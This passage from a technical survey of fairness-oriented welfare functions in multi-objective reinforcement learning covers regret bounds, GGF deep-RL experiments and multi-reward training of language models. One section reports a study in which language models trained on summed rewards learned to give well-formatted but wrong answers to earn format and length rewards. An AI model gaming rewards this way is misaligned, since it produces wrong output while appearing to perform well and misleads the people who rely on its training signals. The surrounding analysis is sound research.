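| Criterion | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper bound divided by the highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| GGF | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
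| Nash welfare (product) | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ | $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ |

If total regret grows like $\sqrt T$, average regret per episode falls like $1/\sqrt T$, as for bandits. The bound for the GGF does not depend on the number of objectives $n$. All objectives share the same transitions, and if an error in the transitions shifts every expected return by at most $e$, the GGF also shifts by at most $e$, because its weights sum to one.

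The upper bounds for learning Nash welfare grow exponentially in $n$ and are much larger than those for a GGF, but most of the difference comes from scale, since a product of $n$ returns can be as large as $H^n$, while a GGF cannot exceed $H$. Relative to the highest possible score, the upper bounds differ only by a factor of $n$, so they are weak grounds for preferring a GGF to Nash welfare.

Mandal and Gan's optimistic planning for the GGF takes time that grows like $n^{O(n)}$, because it uses one inequality for every permutation of the weights. They leave a faster approximation to future work. The threshold form appears to avoid this growth, since it replaces the $n!$ inequalities with $n^2$ and keeps the rest of the programme in the form that their efficient method for the minimum handles.

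For the minimum, they also turn the game into a learning algorithm. One algorithm learns a policy for a weighted reward while another adjusts the weights, and the regret bound improves by a factor of $H$ if $n$ is not too large. But this bound uses a more lenient definition of regret, which adds up each objective's returns over all episodes before taking the minimum. If the best policy is worth (5, 5), an agent that alternates between policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) has no regret under the lenient definition but a regret of 5 per episode under the stricter one. The lenient definition therefore suits only people who are present throughout training.

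As with bandits, the bounds are a poor guide to how long training will take. For 100 steps, 1,000 states and four actions, the upper bound on the average regret falls below the highest possible score only after about $4\times10^{10}$ episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 30,000 here. The guarantee must hold for even the hardest process of that size, and a real crossing or reservoir may be much easier. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can keep separate counts for every state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image.

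Low regret does not by itself protect the worst-off objective, because the theorems bound the loss in the GGF, not in any single return. If the available policies have returns (5, 5) and (0, 16), their GGF scores under the weights (0.7, 0.3) are 5 and 4.8. An agent that always follows the second policy has a regret of only 0.2 per episode, even though its return on the first objective is 0.

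## Deep reinforcement learning experiments in simulated tasks

The guarantees for episodic learning require separate counts for every state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the counts with a neural network that generalises between similar states. This makes large problems manageable, but the guarantees no longer apply, so evidence that the methods work has to come from experiments. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms to the GGF, and two papers from 2026 build on their work.

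### Choosing actions by the GGF of their values

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much discounted reward will follow each action in the current state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. GGF-DQN keeps a separate estimate for each objective, so a light with four phases and four roads needs 16 outputs. If the agent receives the reward vector $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the estimate moves towards

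$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}\ \mathrm{GGF}_w\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big).$$

The network has to predict vectors because GGF scores do not add up over time, so it could not compute the score for a whole episode from the scores of its parts.

The formula scores each possible next state separately, whereas the welfare of expected returns requires averaging the returns across those states first. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, by Jensen's inequality, GGF-DQN optimises a lower bound on the intended objective. In the earlier example where a coin toss leads to state X or state Y, it chooses (4, 4) in both states, although another plan averages (5, 5).

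Jensen's inequality does not cover a second gap. In the earlier three-state example, GGF-DQN computes the value of going Up in the first state as 9, which assumes the agent will go Up again. But if the agent acts on its current estimates alone, as an ordinary DQN does, it chooses Down in the second state and gets only 8.5.

### Weighting each objective's gradient by its rank

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a stochastic policy. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than the policy's average from the same state. A second network, the critic, estimates that average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works similarly but limits how far one update can change the action probabilities.

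GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO use a critic with one output per objective. Averaging its estimates over stored initial states gives an estimate of the expected return vector $J$. The algorithm sorts this vector, gives the largest weight to the lowest value, and combines the objectives' gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{GGF}_w(J)=\sum_{i} w_{\mathrm{rank}(i)}\,\nabla_\theta J_i .$$

Each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step with linear weights, except that the algorithm reassigns the weights before every step.

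For example, suppose a light chooses once between a main road, where green clears 10 cars, and a side road, where it clears 6. The policy gives the main road green with probability $p$, so $J=(10p,\ 6-6p)$. At $p=0.5$ the returns are (5, 3). The side road is worse off, so under halving weights it has a weight of 2/3 and the main road 1/3. Green for the main road yields (10, 0), an advantage of (5, −3), and the weighted advantage is

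$$\tfrac13\cdot 5-\tfrac23\cdot 3=-\tfrac13 .$$

The update therefore makes green for the main road less likely. With equal weights, the advantage would be +1, and the same experience would make green for the main road more likely. If $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient is −1/6, and a step of size 1 lowers $p$ to 0.458. The returns become (4.58, 3.25), and the GGF rises from 3.67 to 3.69.

The GGF is highest at $p=0.375$, where each road clears 3.75 cars, for a total of 7.5. Equal weights lead to $p=1$ and returns of (10, 0), for a total of 10 cars and a GGF of 3.33.

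### Near-ties

Near the optimum, the two roads keep swapping ranks, and the gradient jumps each time. At $p=0.38$, the main road's return is 3.80 and the side road's is 3.72. The side road is worse off, and a step of size 1 lowers $p$ to 0.344. The main road is then worse off, with 3.44 against 3.94, so it gets the weight of 2/3, and the next step raises $p$ to 0.60. This reduces the side road's return to 2.40 and the GGF to 3.60.

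Smaller steps shrink these swings. Close to the tie, an update in favour of the main road is seven times as large as one in favour of the side road, so the policy stays near the optimum when one update in eight favours the main road. The average weights are then 3/8 for the main road and 5/8 for the side road. Both actions score 3.75 under these linear weights, so the alternating updates produce the weights that a designer would otherwise have to search for.

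Errors in the critic change where the policy settles. If the critic misjudges which road has the lower return, the policy takes the large step when it should take the small one. One such mistake cancels seven correct updates, so the policy settles where the critic gets the order wrong one time in eight. If the error in the estimated gap between the roads is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens at returns of about (4.11, 3.53). The GGF is 3.73, almost the maximum, but the worse-off road clears 3.53 cars when it could clear 3.75.

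### Otters, traffic lights and a data centre

The 2020 experiments cover three simulated tasks. All use weights that halve from rank to rank.

In species conservation, the two objectives are the scaled population densities of sea otters and northern abalone, which the otters eat. The agent chooses among five actions, such as introducing otters or enforcing measures against abalone poaching, over 3,650 steps that represent ten years. In traffic control, the agent sets the phase of one eight-lane crossing, and the four objectives are the negative waiting times of the four directions. In the data centre, the agent allocates bandwidth to 16 hosts. Siddique and colleagues trained each algorithm with 50 random seeds on the first two tasks and 20 on the third. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds give independent runs of the same algorithm.)

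The experiments compared GGF-DQN, GGF-A2C and GGF-PPO with the ordinary versions, which maximise the equally weighted average, and with simple baselines such as a traffic light with an optimised fixed cycle. The data-centre comparison excluded both DQN versions because the task has continuous actions. In species conservation, each trained policy was run 50 times, and the GGF was computed from the average of the return vectors.

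In every task, each GGF algorithm had a higher GGF score than its ordinary version and a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across objectives divided by their mean). GGF-PPO scored highest in traffic control. In species conservation, the worse-off species also had a higher density under every GGF algorithm. The conclusions were similar with much steeper weights, each a tenth of the one before, and in a traffic test of GGF-PPO in which the flow changed over the day.

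The GGF scores mainly show that the optimiser works. An agent trained to maximise a GGF should score higher on that GGF than one trained to maximise the average, just as the ordinary agents score higher than the GGF agents on the average. The coefficient of variation is a separate measure, but it can be very low for a policy that earns almost no return on any objective. The return of the worst-off objective is the most informative figure, because a higher value means that the policy does better on that objective.

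The data-centre task is easier than one would expect with 16 objectives. A host's reward is its bandwidth $a_i$ multiplied by $1-2q$, where $q$ is the length of the longest queue in the network. This factor is the same for all hosts, so equal bandwidth gives equal rewards. The hard part is learning how much traffic the network can carry. A baseline that always gives every host the maximum bandwidth had the lowest GGF score, even though it treats all hosts alike. The halving weights also put 94% of the total weight on the four worst-off hosts, so the task is a weak test of trade-offs among the other twelve.

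GGF-DQN did well in species conservation but poorly in traffic control. Siddique and colleagues suggest that this is because the traffic task requires random policies, which DQN cannot learn, and because the agent does not see the full state. A simpler explanation may be that both DQN versions, according to the paper's table of settings, use a rectified linear output, which turns negative numbers into zero. Waiting times enter the reward with a minus sign, so no value in this task is above zero. If the table is right, neither network could represent the negative values it had to learn.

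### Many agents and many policies

The algorithms so far use one controller that observes every objective. With decentralised agents, each representing one user, the weight on an agent's reward depends on how that reward ranks among all the agents' rewards, which the agent cannot work out from its own reward alone. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) divide the policy network into two sub-networks, one for efficiency and one for equity. Their method works with any welfare function that has a gradient or subgradient, including the GGF, and agents can train centrally or separately. They report that both sub-networks matter and that the method can do much better than earlier ones on efficiency and equity.

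A different extension learns many policies at once, so that users can choose among them later. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* does this with a Lorenz-based version of the Pareto conditioned network (PCN). The network takes the state and a desired return vector as input and learns to predict actions that lead to that return. The user therefore picks a target return instead of a weight vector.

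In June 2026, Siddique and colleagues proposed conditioning the network on weights instead. They started from Envelope, an existing algorithm that trains one network for all linear weights by feeding it a different weight vector each time. Their first variant, F-MDQ, selects the next action using a GGF rather than the linear score. The second, FN-MDQ, also feeds the accrued rewards into the network, and the third, FNS-MDQ, additionally draws its actions at random.

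They tested the variants with five seeds on species conservation, a grid world with three kinds of resource, and an online shop that chooses advertisements for seven products. The baselines were Envelope, PCN and GPI-LS, which trains on the weight vectors with the largest estimated improvement. According to the plots, the new variants had the highest GGF scores in all three tasks. They usually had the lowest coefficient of variation too, although FNS-MDQ's was higher in the grid world, where it also collected more in total.

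The paper gives numbers for hypervolume, the volume of the region of return vectors that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point:

| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Grid world (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
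| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

Hypervolume measures the range and quality of a set of policies, and it can be large even when the policies are very unequal. Envelope and F-MDQ give the clearest comparison because they have the same network and settings and differ only in how they select actions. F-MDQ's average hypervolume is slightly lower than Envelope's in every task, but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The variants with accrued rewards and random actions have larger hypervolumes, but the experiments do not include a version of Envelope with those additions, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from the GGF or from the additions.

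The printed formulas don't explain why FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ did better, though the code may differ from them. FN-MDQ picks the action whose future value has the highest GGF, without adding the accrued rewards to that value. In the paper's own example, where the agent has already accrued (10, 0), this rule would choose (5, 5) over (0, 10), even though (0, 10) would even out the totals. FNS-MDQ averages the actions' GGF scores, weighted by their probabilities. With GGF weights (0.7, 0.3), actions worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 3, so a coin toss between them also scores 3, even though its average reward is (5, 5).

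Another test in species conservation used weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Siddique and colleagues conclude that Envelope fails to produce fair solutions for such preferences. But Envelope assigns each weight to a particular species, so a weight of 0.9 on one species means favouring it. The new variants assign weights by rank. If they sort the weights first, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) define the same objective, so we should expect balanced results in both cases.

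### Reshaping a frozen policy

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* asks whether a designer can make an existing policy fairer without retraining it. The ordinary policy $\pi$, trained on total reward, stays fixed. A second network learns from recordings of that policy, with 10% random actions mixed in, to predict how much welfare each action will add given the rewards so far. At each step the agent multiplies the original probabilities by a factor that grows with the welfare score $q(a)$:

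$$\pi'(a)\ \propto\ \pi(a)\,e^{\lambda q(a)} .$$

Suppose the original policy takes one action with probability 0.98 and a fairer one with probability 0.02, and their welfare scores are −1 and +1 respectively. With $\lambda=1$ the fairer action's probability rises to 0.13, and with $\lambda=2$ it rises to 0.53. An action that the original policy never takes still has probability zero.

The method has two limitations. First, it rescales the welfare scores at every step to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across actions, so with two actions the scores are always −1 and +1, whether the difference in welfare is trivial or large. Second, its predictions assume that the agent returns to the original policy after the next action, so they can miss the benefit of a long detour if an agent following that policy would turn back before completing it.

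The experiments compare ordinary, reshaped and GGF-trained agents on three tasks. In the species conservation task, run with 20 seeds, the reshaped agents had the lowest coefficient of variation and the highest minimum population. Every action in this task is a management measure available at any time, so one-step corrections may be enough.

The other two tasks require travel. In Harvest–Regrow, with five seeds, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat, which regrow at different rates. In Four-Room, with ten seeds, it collects three kinds of resource in a 13 × 13 maze. The average returns were:

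| Agent | Harvest–Regrow: total | Worst crop | Best crop | Four-Room: total | Worst resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.32 | 0.01 | 700.15 | 289.97 | 0.03 |
| Reshaped PPO | **804.14** | 0.03 | 723.54 | **296.49** | 0.22 |
| GGF-PPO | 483.12 | **52.12** | 203.46 | 280.14 | **57.05** |
| A2C | 599.80 | 0.01 | 599.59 | 281.22 | 0.18 |
| Reshaped A2C | 694.97 | 0.02 | 625.19 | 269.15 | 0.33 |
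| GGF-A2C | 613.50 | 0.00 | 613.33 | 257.21 | 2.79 |
| DQN | 529.89 | 0.09 | 505.61 | 286.42 | 0.31 |
| Reshaped DQN | 638.92 | 0.22 | 573.61 | 287.43 | 0.25 |
| GGF-DQN | 618.93 | 0.05 | 558.65 | 285.77 | 0.24 |

Only GGF-PPO achieved a substantial return on the worst-off objective in both tasks. In Harvest–Regrow, GGF-A2C harvested almost nothing but its best crop, as ordinary A2C did. In Four-Room, GGF-A2C's average for the worst resource was 2.79 with a standard deviation of 10.74, which suggests that only a few runs collected that resource. Reshaping lowered the coefficient of variation in every case but left the worst-off objective with almost no return.

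The text reports that the reshaped policies reach welfare comparable to the GGF methods in Harvest–Regrow with lower inequality. The table in the paper supports the second part only for A2C. For PPO, the coefficient of variation is 0.88 after reshaping and 0.28 with GGF training, and for DQN it is 0.93 and 0.87. (These figures seem to use a scale on which 1 means that a single crop provides everything. The ordinary coefficient for four crops would then be about 1.73.)

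GGF-A2C's result is due to the training, not the weights, because training failed to find a policy that was available and much better by GGF-A2C's own criterion. The 2020 experiments used halving weights, which are (8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15) for four objectives. With these weights, the average returns imply a GGF between 79 and 87 for GGF-PPO, depending on the two middle crops. GGF-A2C reaches about 41, which is below ordinary PPO's 47.

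A likely reason is that rank weights set priorities but do not make an agent explore. If the agent has never harvested berries, the estimated gradient for berries is zero, and multiplying it by 8/15 leaves it at zero. The only gradient left comes from the crop the agent already harvests, so GGF-A2C moves in the same direction as ordinary A2C, with a smaller weight. The settings may also have contributed, because the experimenters tuned the ordinary agents but ran the GGF agents with the 2020 settings, which Siddique and colleagues had chosen for other tasks. The results therefore show that GGF training can fail badly on a new task with old settings, but not how often it would fail after proper tuning.

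### The cost in total reward

In Harvest–Regrow, GGF-PPO's total is 31% below that of ordinary PPO. In Four-Room it is only 3% below, even though the worst resource rises from almost nothing to 57. The loss in total from protecting the worst-off objective thus depends heavily on the task. For the 2020 tasks, Siddique and colleagues describe the loss in average performance as limited, but they show it in learning curves and give no percentages.

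Even the 31% loss is uncertain, because ordinary PPO did not find the highest total reward. Reshaping raised the total from 700 to 804, and measured against 804, GGF-PPO's loss is 40%. With DQN, by contrast, GGF training raised the total in Harvest–Regrow from 530 to 619. This doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without lowering total reward, because the worst crop's return fell from 0.09 to 0.05. GGF-DQN was better than DQN at harvesting the easy crops.

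### Tuned linear weights and max-min training

The learned baselines in the 2020 paper all use equal linear weights. Comparing against them shows that someone who cares about the worst-off objective should not simply add up the rewards, but it does not show that sorting is better than choosing linear weights carefully. When policies may be random, every GGF optimum is also optimal for some linear weights, so a stronger baseline would train with many sets of linear weights and keep the policy with the highest GGF. For two species, trying 21 evenly spaced pairs of weights would take 21 training runs. For 16 hosts, even five possible levels per host give about 150 billion combinations. Rank weights therefore save the most training runs in problems with many objectives, but species conservation, the most common task in these experiments, has only two.

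The comparison with Envelope and GPI-LS comes closest to this test, since both learn policies for many linear weights. But Siddique and colleagues scored all the Pareto-optimal policies in each set. A user who cares about fairness would pick the policy with the highest GGF, or mix several policies, and might do much better than the scores for the whole set suggest. Siddique and colleagues also left out the Lorenz-based network, the closest competitor they discuss, and gave PCN a much smaller network than the other methods.

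The evidence on max-min training, which maximises only the lowest return, is indirect. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* compares its algorithm with a DQN trained on the average and with a version of the 2020 DQN that maximises the expected minimum. Its algorithm achieved the highest minimum return in traffic control. The modified DQN learned slowly in Four-Room, because the events it needed to learn from were rare early in training. This fits the explanation for GGF-A2C's failure, but the modified DQN maximises the minimum rather than a GGF with several positive weights, so the result does not show whether GGF or max-min training works better. Species conservation offered an easy comparison, because the ecologists who developed the original model had used the lower of the two species' rewards at each step as a single reward. The 2020 paper replaced this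 reward with a vector and did not test against it.

The studies also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Umer Siddique co-wrote the 2020 paper, the work on decentralised agents and both papers from 2026, and three of these four use species conservation. All three rely on the same ecological model, in which the scaling of the two densities determines which species counts as worse off. A problem with that scaling would affect all three results. On the two tasks with travel, which were not among the 2020 tasks, GGF-DQN failed and GGF-A2C nearly always failed.

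GGF-PPO's return on the worst crop averaged 52.12, with a standard deviation of 27.75, compared with 0.01 for ordinary PPO. If that standard deviation is the spread across the five training runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average is about 18 to 87. The gain over ordinary PPO is clear, but five runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

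## Evidence from training language models on several rewards

After training a language model on text, developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a program or another network scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers often score several qualities, such as correctness and format, and combine the scores in a weighted sum.

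No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model on an OWA or GGF of several rewards or of several user groups' rewards. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies a GGF to policies that are already trained, but only in simulated control tasks. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on rewards combined using equal weights, weights that change during training, a product, or the minimum.

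### Wrong answers in the right format

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the response consists of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and falls to 0 at 3,000.

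In a run with equal weights, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. By step 40, most answers were short, well formatted and wrong. Format and length were easier to earn than accuracy, though none of the three rewards was faulty.

With the rewards in the order accuracy, format, length, a wrong answer that earns the other two rewards has the reward vector (0, 1, 1). Equal weights give it 2/3 of the maximum score. The GGF weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) lower this to 2/7 + 1/7 = 3/7. But a correct, well-formatted answer that fails on length has the vector (1, 1, 0), which sorts to the same list and also scores 3/7. A correct answer that fails on both format and length scores only 1/7. When every reward is 0 or 1, the GGF and the mean of a single response both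 depend only on how many rewards it earns.

The training algorithm further weakens the effect of the GGF weights. Yuan and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes eight responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the eight responses have the reward vector (0, 1, 1) and the other four have (0, 0, 1). The advantages are then +1 and −1 under both equal weights and the GGF weights, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

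The weights matter if scores in the group take at least three values. For example, if one response earns all three rewards, four well-formatted wrong answers have (0, 1, 1) and three responses have (0, 0, 1), the GGF weights lower the advantage of those four from 0.38 to 0.13. They raise the advantage of the fully correct response from 1.89 to 2.29. The weights would help in this group, but they cannot make the model learn accuracy from a group in which every answer is wrong.

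### Ranking within a response or across many

These calculations sort the rewards of each response separately. A designer can instead average each reward over many responses, sort the averages, and apply the resulting weights to every response. At step 40, accuracy had by far the lowest average, so it would get the weight of 4/7. A wrong answer with good format and length would still score 3/7, but a correct answer that fails only on length would score 6/7 if format had a lower average than length, and 5/7 if length had the lower average. A correct answer that fails on both format and length would still score 4/7.

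Earlier in training, the same rule could have made the problem worse. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the two models, averaged 55.9% on accuracy, 25.6% on format and 56.4% on length on the test problems. If the averages in training had the same order, format would get a weight of 4/7, accuracy 2/7 and length 1/7. A wrong answer that earned the format and length rewards would then score 5/7, more than the 2/3 it gets under equal weights. The rule would give accuracy the largest weight only once its average was the lowest.

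Choosing between the two is the same as choosing between expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns, with each response treated as an episode. A formula in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) shows that the choice makes no difference for linear weights. For a GGF, the right choice depends on what the rewards measure. If they measure qualities that every response needs, such as correctness and formatting, they should be ranked within each response, because a user who gets a neat but wrong answer gains nothing from a correct but badly formatted answer to someone else's question.

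User groups who disagree are a different case, because one response to a divisive question may be unable to satisfy them all. *APPA* (2026), which adapts how it combines group rewards during training, averages each group's score over all test questions before taking the minimum across groups. With scores from 0 to 1, this minimum can be 0.5 even if every response scores 0 with one of the groups.

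Another option is to rebalance the weights within one response, as *MATO* (2026) does. It keeps a running total of each reward as the model writes and moves weight towards rewards with low totals. Like the permutation form of the GGF, it treats the weights as chosen by an adversary, but it keeps them close to weights the user has chosen for named preferences.

### Moving weight towards low scores

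Yuan and colleagues compared equal weights with several alternatives. One baseline gives more weight to rewards with lower scores. It is the closest to a GGF, although its weights do not depend on ranks. Another gives more weight to rewards that are improving quickly. Their own method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. They also tried fixed linear weights that give accuracy twice the weight of each other reward.

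The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The last column applies the weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) to the three averages.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean | GGF of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 38.7 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| Double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 | 67.9 |
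| More weight on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| More weight on fast improvement | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | **80.7** | **70.2** |
| AMRP | **60.7** | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 64.5 |

Giving more weight to low scores raised accuracy by 6 points over equal weights, but accuracy was still 12 points lower than before this training. For a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, it barely changed accuracy. When the models had to answer questions with citations, the same weighting raised the average of correctness and citation quality from 51.0 to 57.6 for one model and from 59.2 to 66.1 for another. In open-ended conversation, where the rewards mostly rose together, it scored slightly below equal weights. Moving weight to the lowest score thus sometimes helps, but this evidence gives no reason to expect a reliable gain.

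AMRP had the highest accuracy, but most of its gain did not depend on finding the lowest reward. Without the signal for low scores, its accuracy was 57.0. The main results also come from single runs. Yuan and colleagues tried several settings on these benchmarks, and the default settings had the highest accuracy, while the others ranged from 54.5 to 59.1. The gain over equal weights is therefore clear, but differences of three or four points between versions of AMRP may be noise.

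AMRP ranks fourth of the five training methods by the GGF of the averages, despite its accuracy, because a GGF treats all three rewards as equally important. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) instead learns a separate weight for each named reward. During training, the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight shifted to accuracy, the harder objective.

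### A product instead of a sum

Other non-linear rules can penalise a response for one very low score. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms the rewards before adding them, so that an improvement counts for more when the reward is low. The transformation follows the Inada conditions from economics, under which an extra unit adds a great deal of value near zero and almost none at very high levels.

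In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a reward based on a product of two scores with a linear reward. The product reward is $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's score and $L$ is the model's. The user's score gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to suitable length and 0.3 to short reasoning. The model's score gives 0.4 to answer quality, 0.2 to length and 0.4 to whether the model reasons about the conversation as a game in the prescribed way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a larger language model judged the quality of most answers.

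Zhu and colleagues report 7.2% higher social welfare than their baselines, which include the linear reward, on the four kinds of task used in training. But they measure social welfare by the same product, so a model trained on the product has a built-in advantage. A separate user study found an 11.3% rise in satisfaction, which is better evidence that users benefit. The study tested the whole method, including the game-theoretic reasoning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the product.

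The comparison is also mild because the two scores overlap. A response that scores 0 for short reasoning and full marks for everything else has $U=0.7$ and $L=1$. The product rule gives it 0.84, the plain mean gives it 0.85, and a GGF with weights (2/3, 1/3) would give it 0.80. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about non-linear rules in general, and it does not show how a GGF would perform.

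### Max-min training for groups of users

Different groups of users may also want different responses. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging their preferences systematically disadvantages minorities. Its evidence comes from controlled data and covers only reward model training, not the behaviour of a finished language model.

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) replaces the average with the minimum. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group reward. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. The minimum is the limiting case of a GGF, with all the weight on the worst-off group.

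*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority less well as its share of the data shrinks. This is probably because a small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate and maximising that reward does little for the group. The paper addresses this by letting the groups' reward models share what they learn. A GGF would have the same weakness as MaxMin-RLHF, because its largest weight may fall on the reward the designer knows least about.

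*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the max-min rule during text generation, so a designer can change the objectives without retraining the model. Its rewards represent attributes of a response, not groups of people.

### What people's choices reveal about their rewards

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to max-min training. They divide users into types and write $r(y;u)$ for the reward that type $u$ gets from response $y$. The chance that a user of this type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ depends only on the difference,

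$$\Pr(y_2\succ y_1\mid u)=\sigma\big(r(y_2;u)-r(y_1;u)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ never decreases. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves every difference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal that constant. A rule for combining the types' rewards is well defined only if it ranks responses in the same way whatever the constants are.

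Suppose there are two types and two responses, and compare the rankings before and after adding 6 to all of type B's rewards:

| | Rewards (A, B) | Mean | Minimum | Product | GGF (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | (5, 5) | 5 | **5** | **25** | **5.0** |
| Response 2 | (10, 2) | **6** | 2 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Response 1, after adding 6 | (5, 11) | 8 | 5 | 55 | 6.8 |
| Response 2, after adding 6 | (10, 8) | **9** | **8** | **80** | **8.6** |

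Type B would make the same choices in both cases. The mean selects Response 2 each time, but the other three rules do not select the same response both times.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only an affine rule (a sum with fixed linear weights plus a constant) avoids such reversals. The rule must be continuous or never fall when a reward rises, and there must be enough responses for rewards to take any value in an interval. Strictly, their argument also permits any increasing function of such a sum, such as its exponential, but that gives the same ranking. They conclude that the result rules out max-min and Nash aggregation.

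They do not mention the GGF, but the argument applies to it unless all its weights are equal. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards does not change a GGF ranking, but adding different constants for different types can, and the data do not determine those constants. Using each type's average reward over prompts does not avoid the problem, because adding a constant to a type's rewards also changes its average.

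The argument applies to rewards inferred from comparisons, but not to the mathematics experiment, where a program fixes what counts as 0 and 1. It also still lets the designer give a named group more weight in a linear sum. Shirali and colleagues prefer the plain average, but accept that the choice is social and political and that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged people.

### Learning the average without labels

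The average also requires more information than pooled comparisons provide. Suppose that 70% of users value a response at 1 more than the alternative, while 30% value it at 4 less, so the average difference is −0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses the response 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, which gives 51.7% overall. A uniform population that values the response at 0.07 more than the alternative would choose it equally often. If annotators are anonymous, the two populations can't be distinguished from the data, even though the average difference is negative in one and positive in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove that this ambiguity prevents any method from reliably learning the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

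Standard training on pooled comparisons instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random user prefers a response to a random alternative. This can accidentally resemble a concern for the worst-off. In one of their examples, three equally common types of user give rewards of (0, 4, 0) to a short summary, (1, 1, 1) to a medium one and (4, 0, 0) to a long one. The Borda count selects the medium summary, as does a GGF with weights (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), although the short and long summaries have higher average rewards. But in another example, the Borda count selects a response that 90% of users slightly prefer and the rest find offensive.

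Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that users' rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. The response that most users choose then also has the higher average reward, so a reward model that predicts the majority's choice recovers the ranking by average reward. With 200 simulated people, based on interviews with real ones, this reduced disagreement with the true average from about 12% to 8%. The method would fail in the 70–30 example, which is not symmetric. Even where it works, it estimates only the average, so a designer cannot use it to identify the worst-off group.

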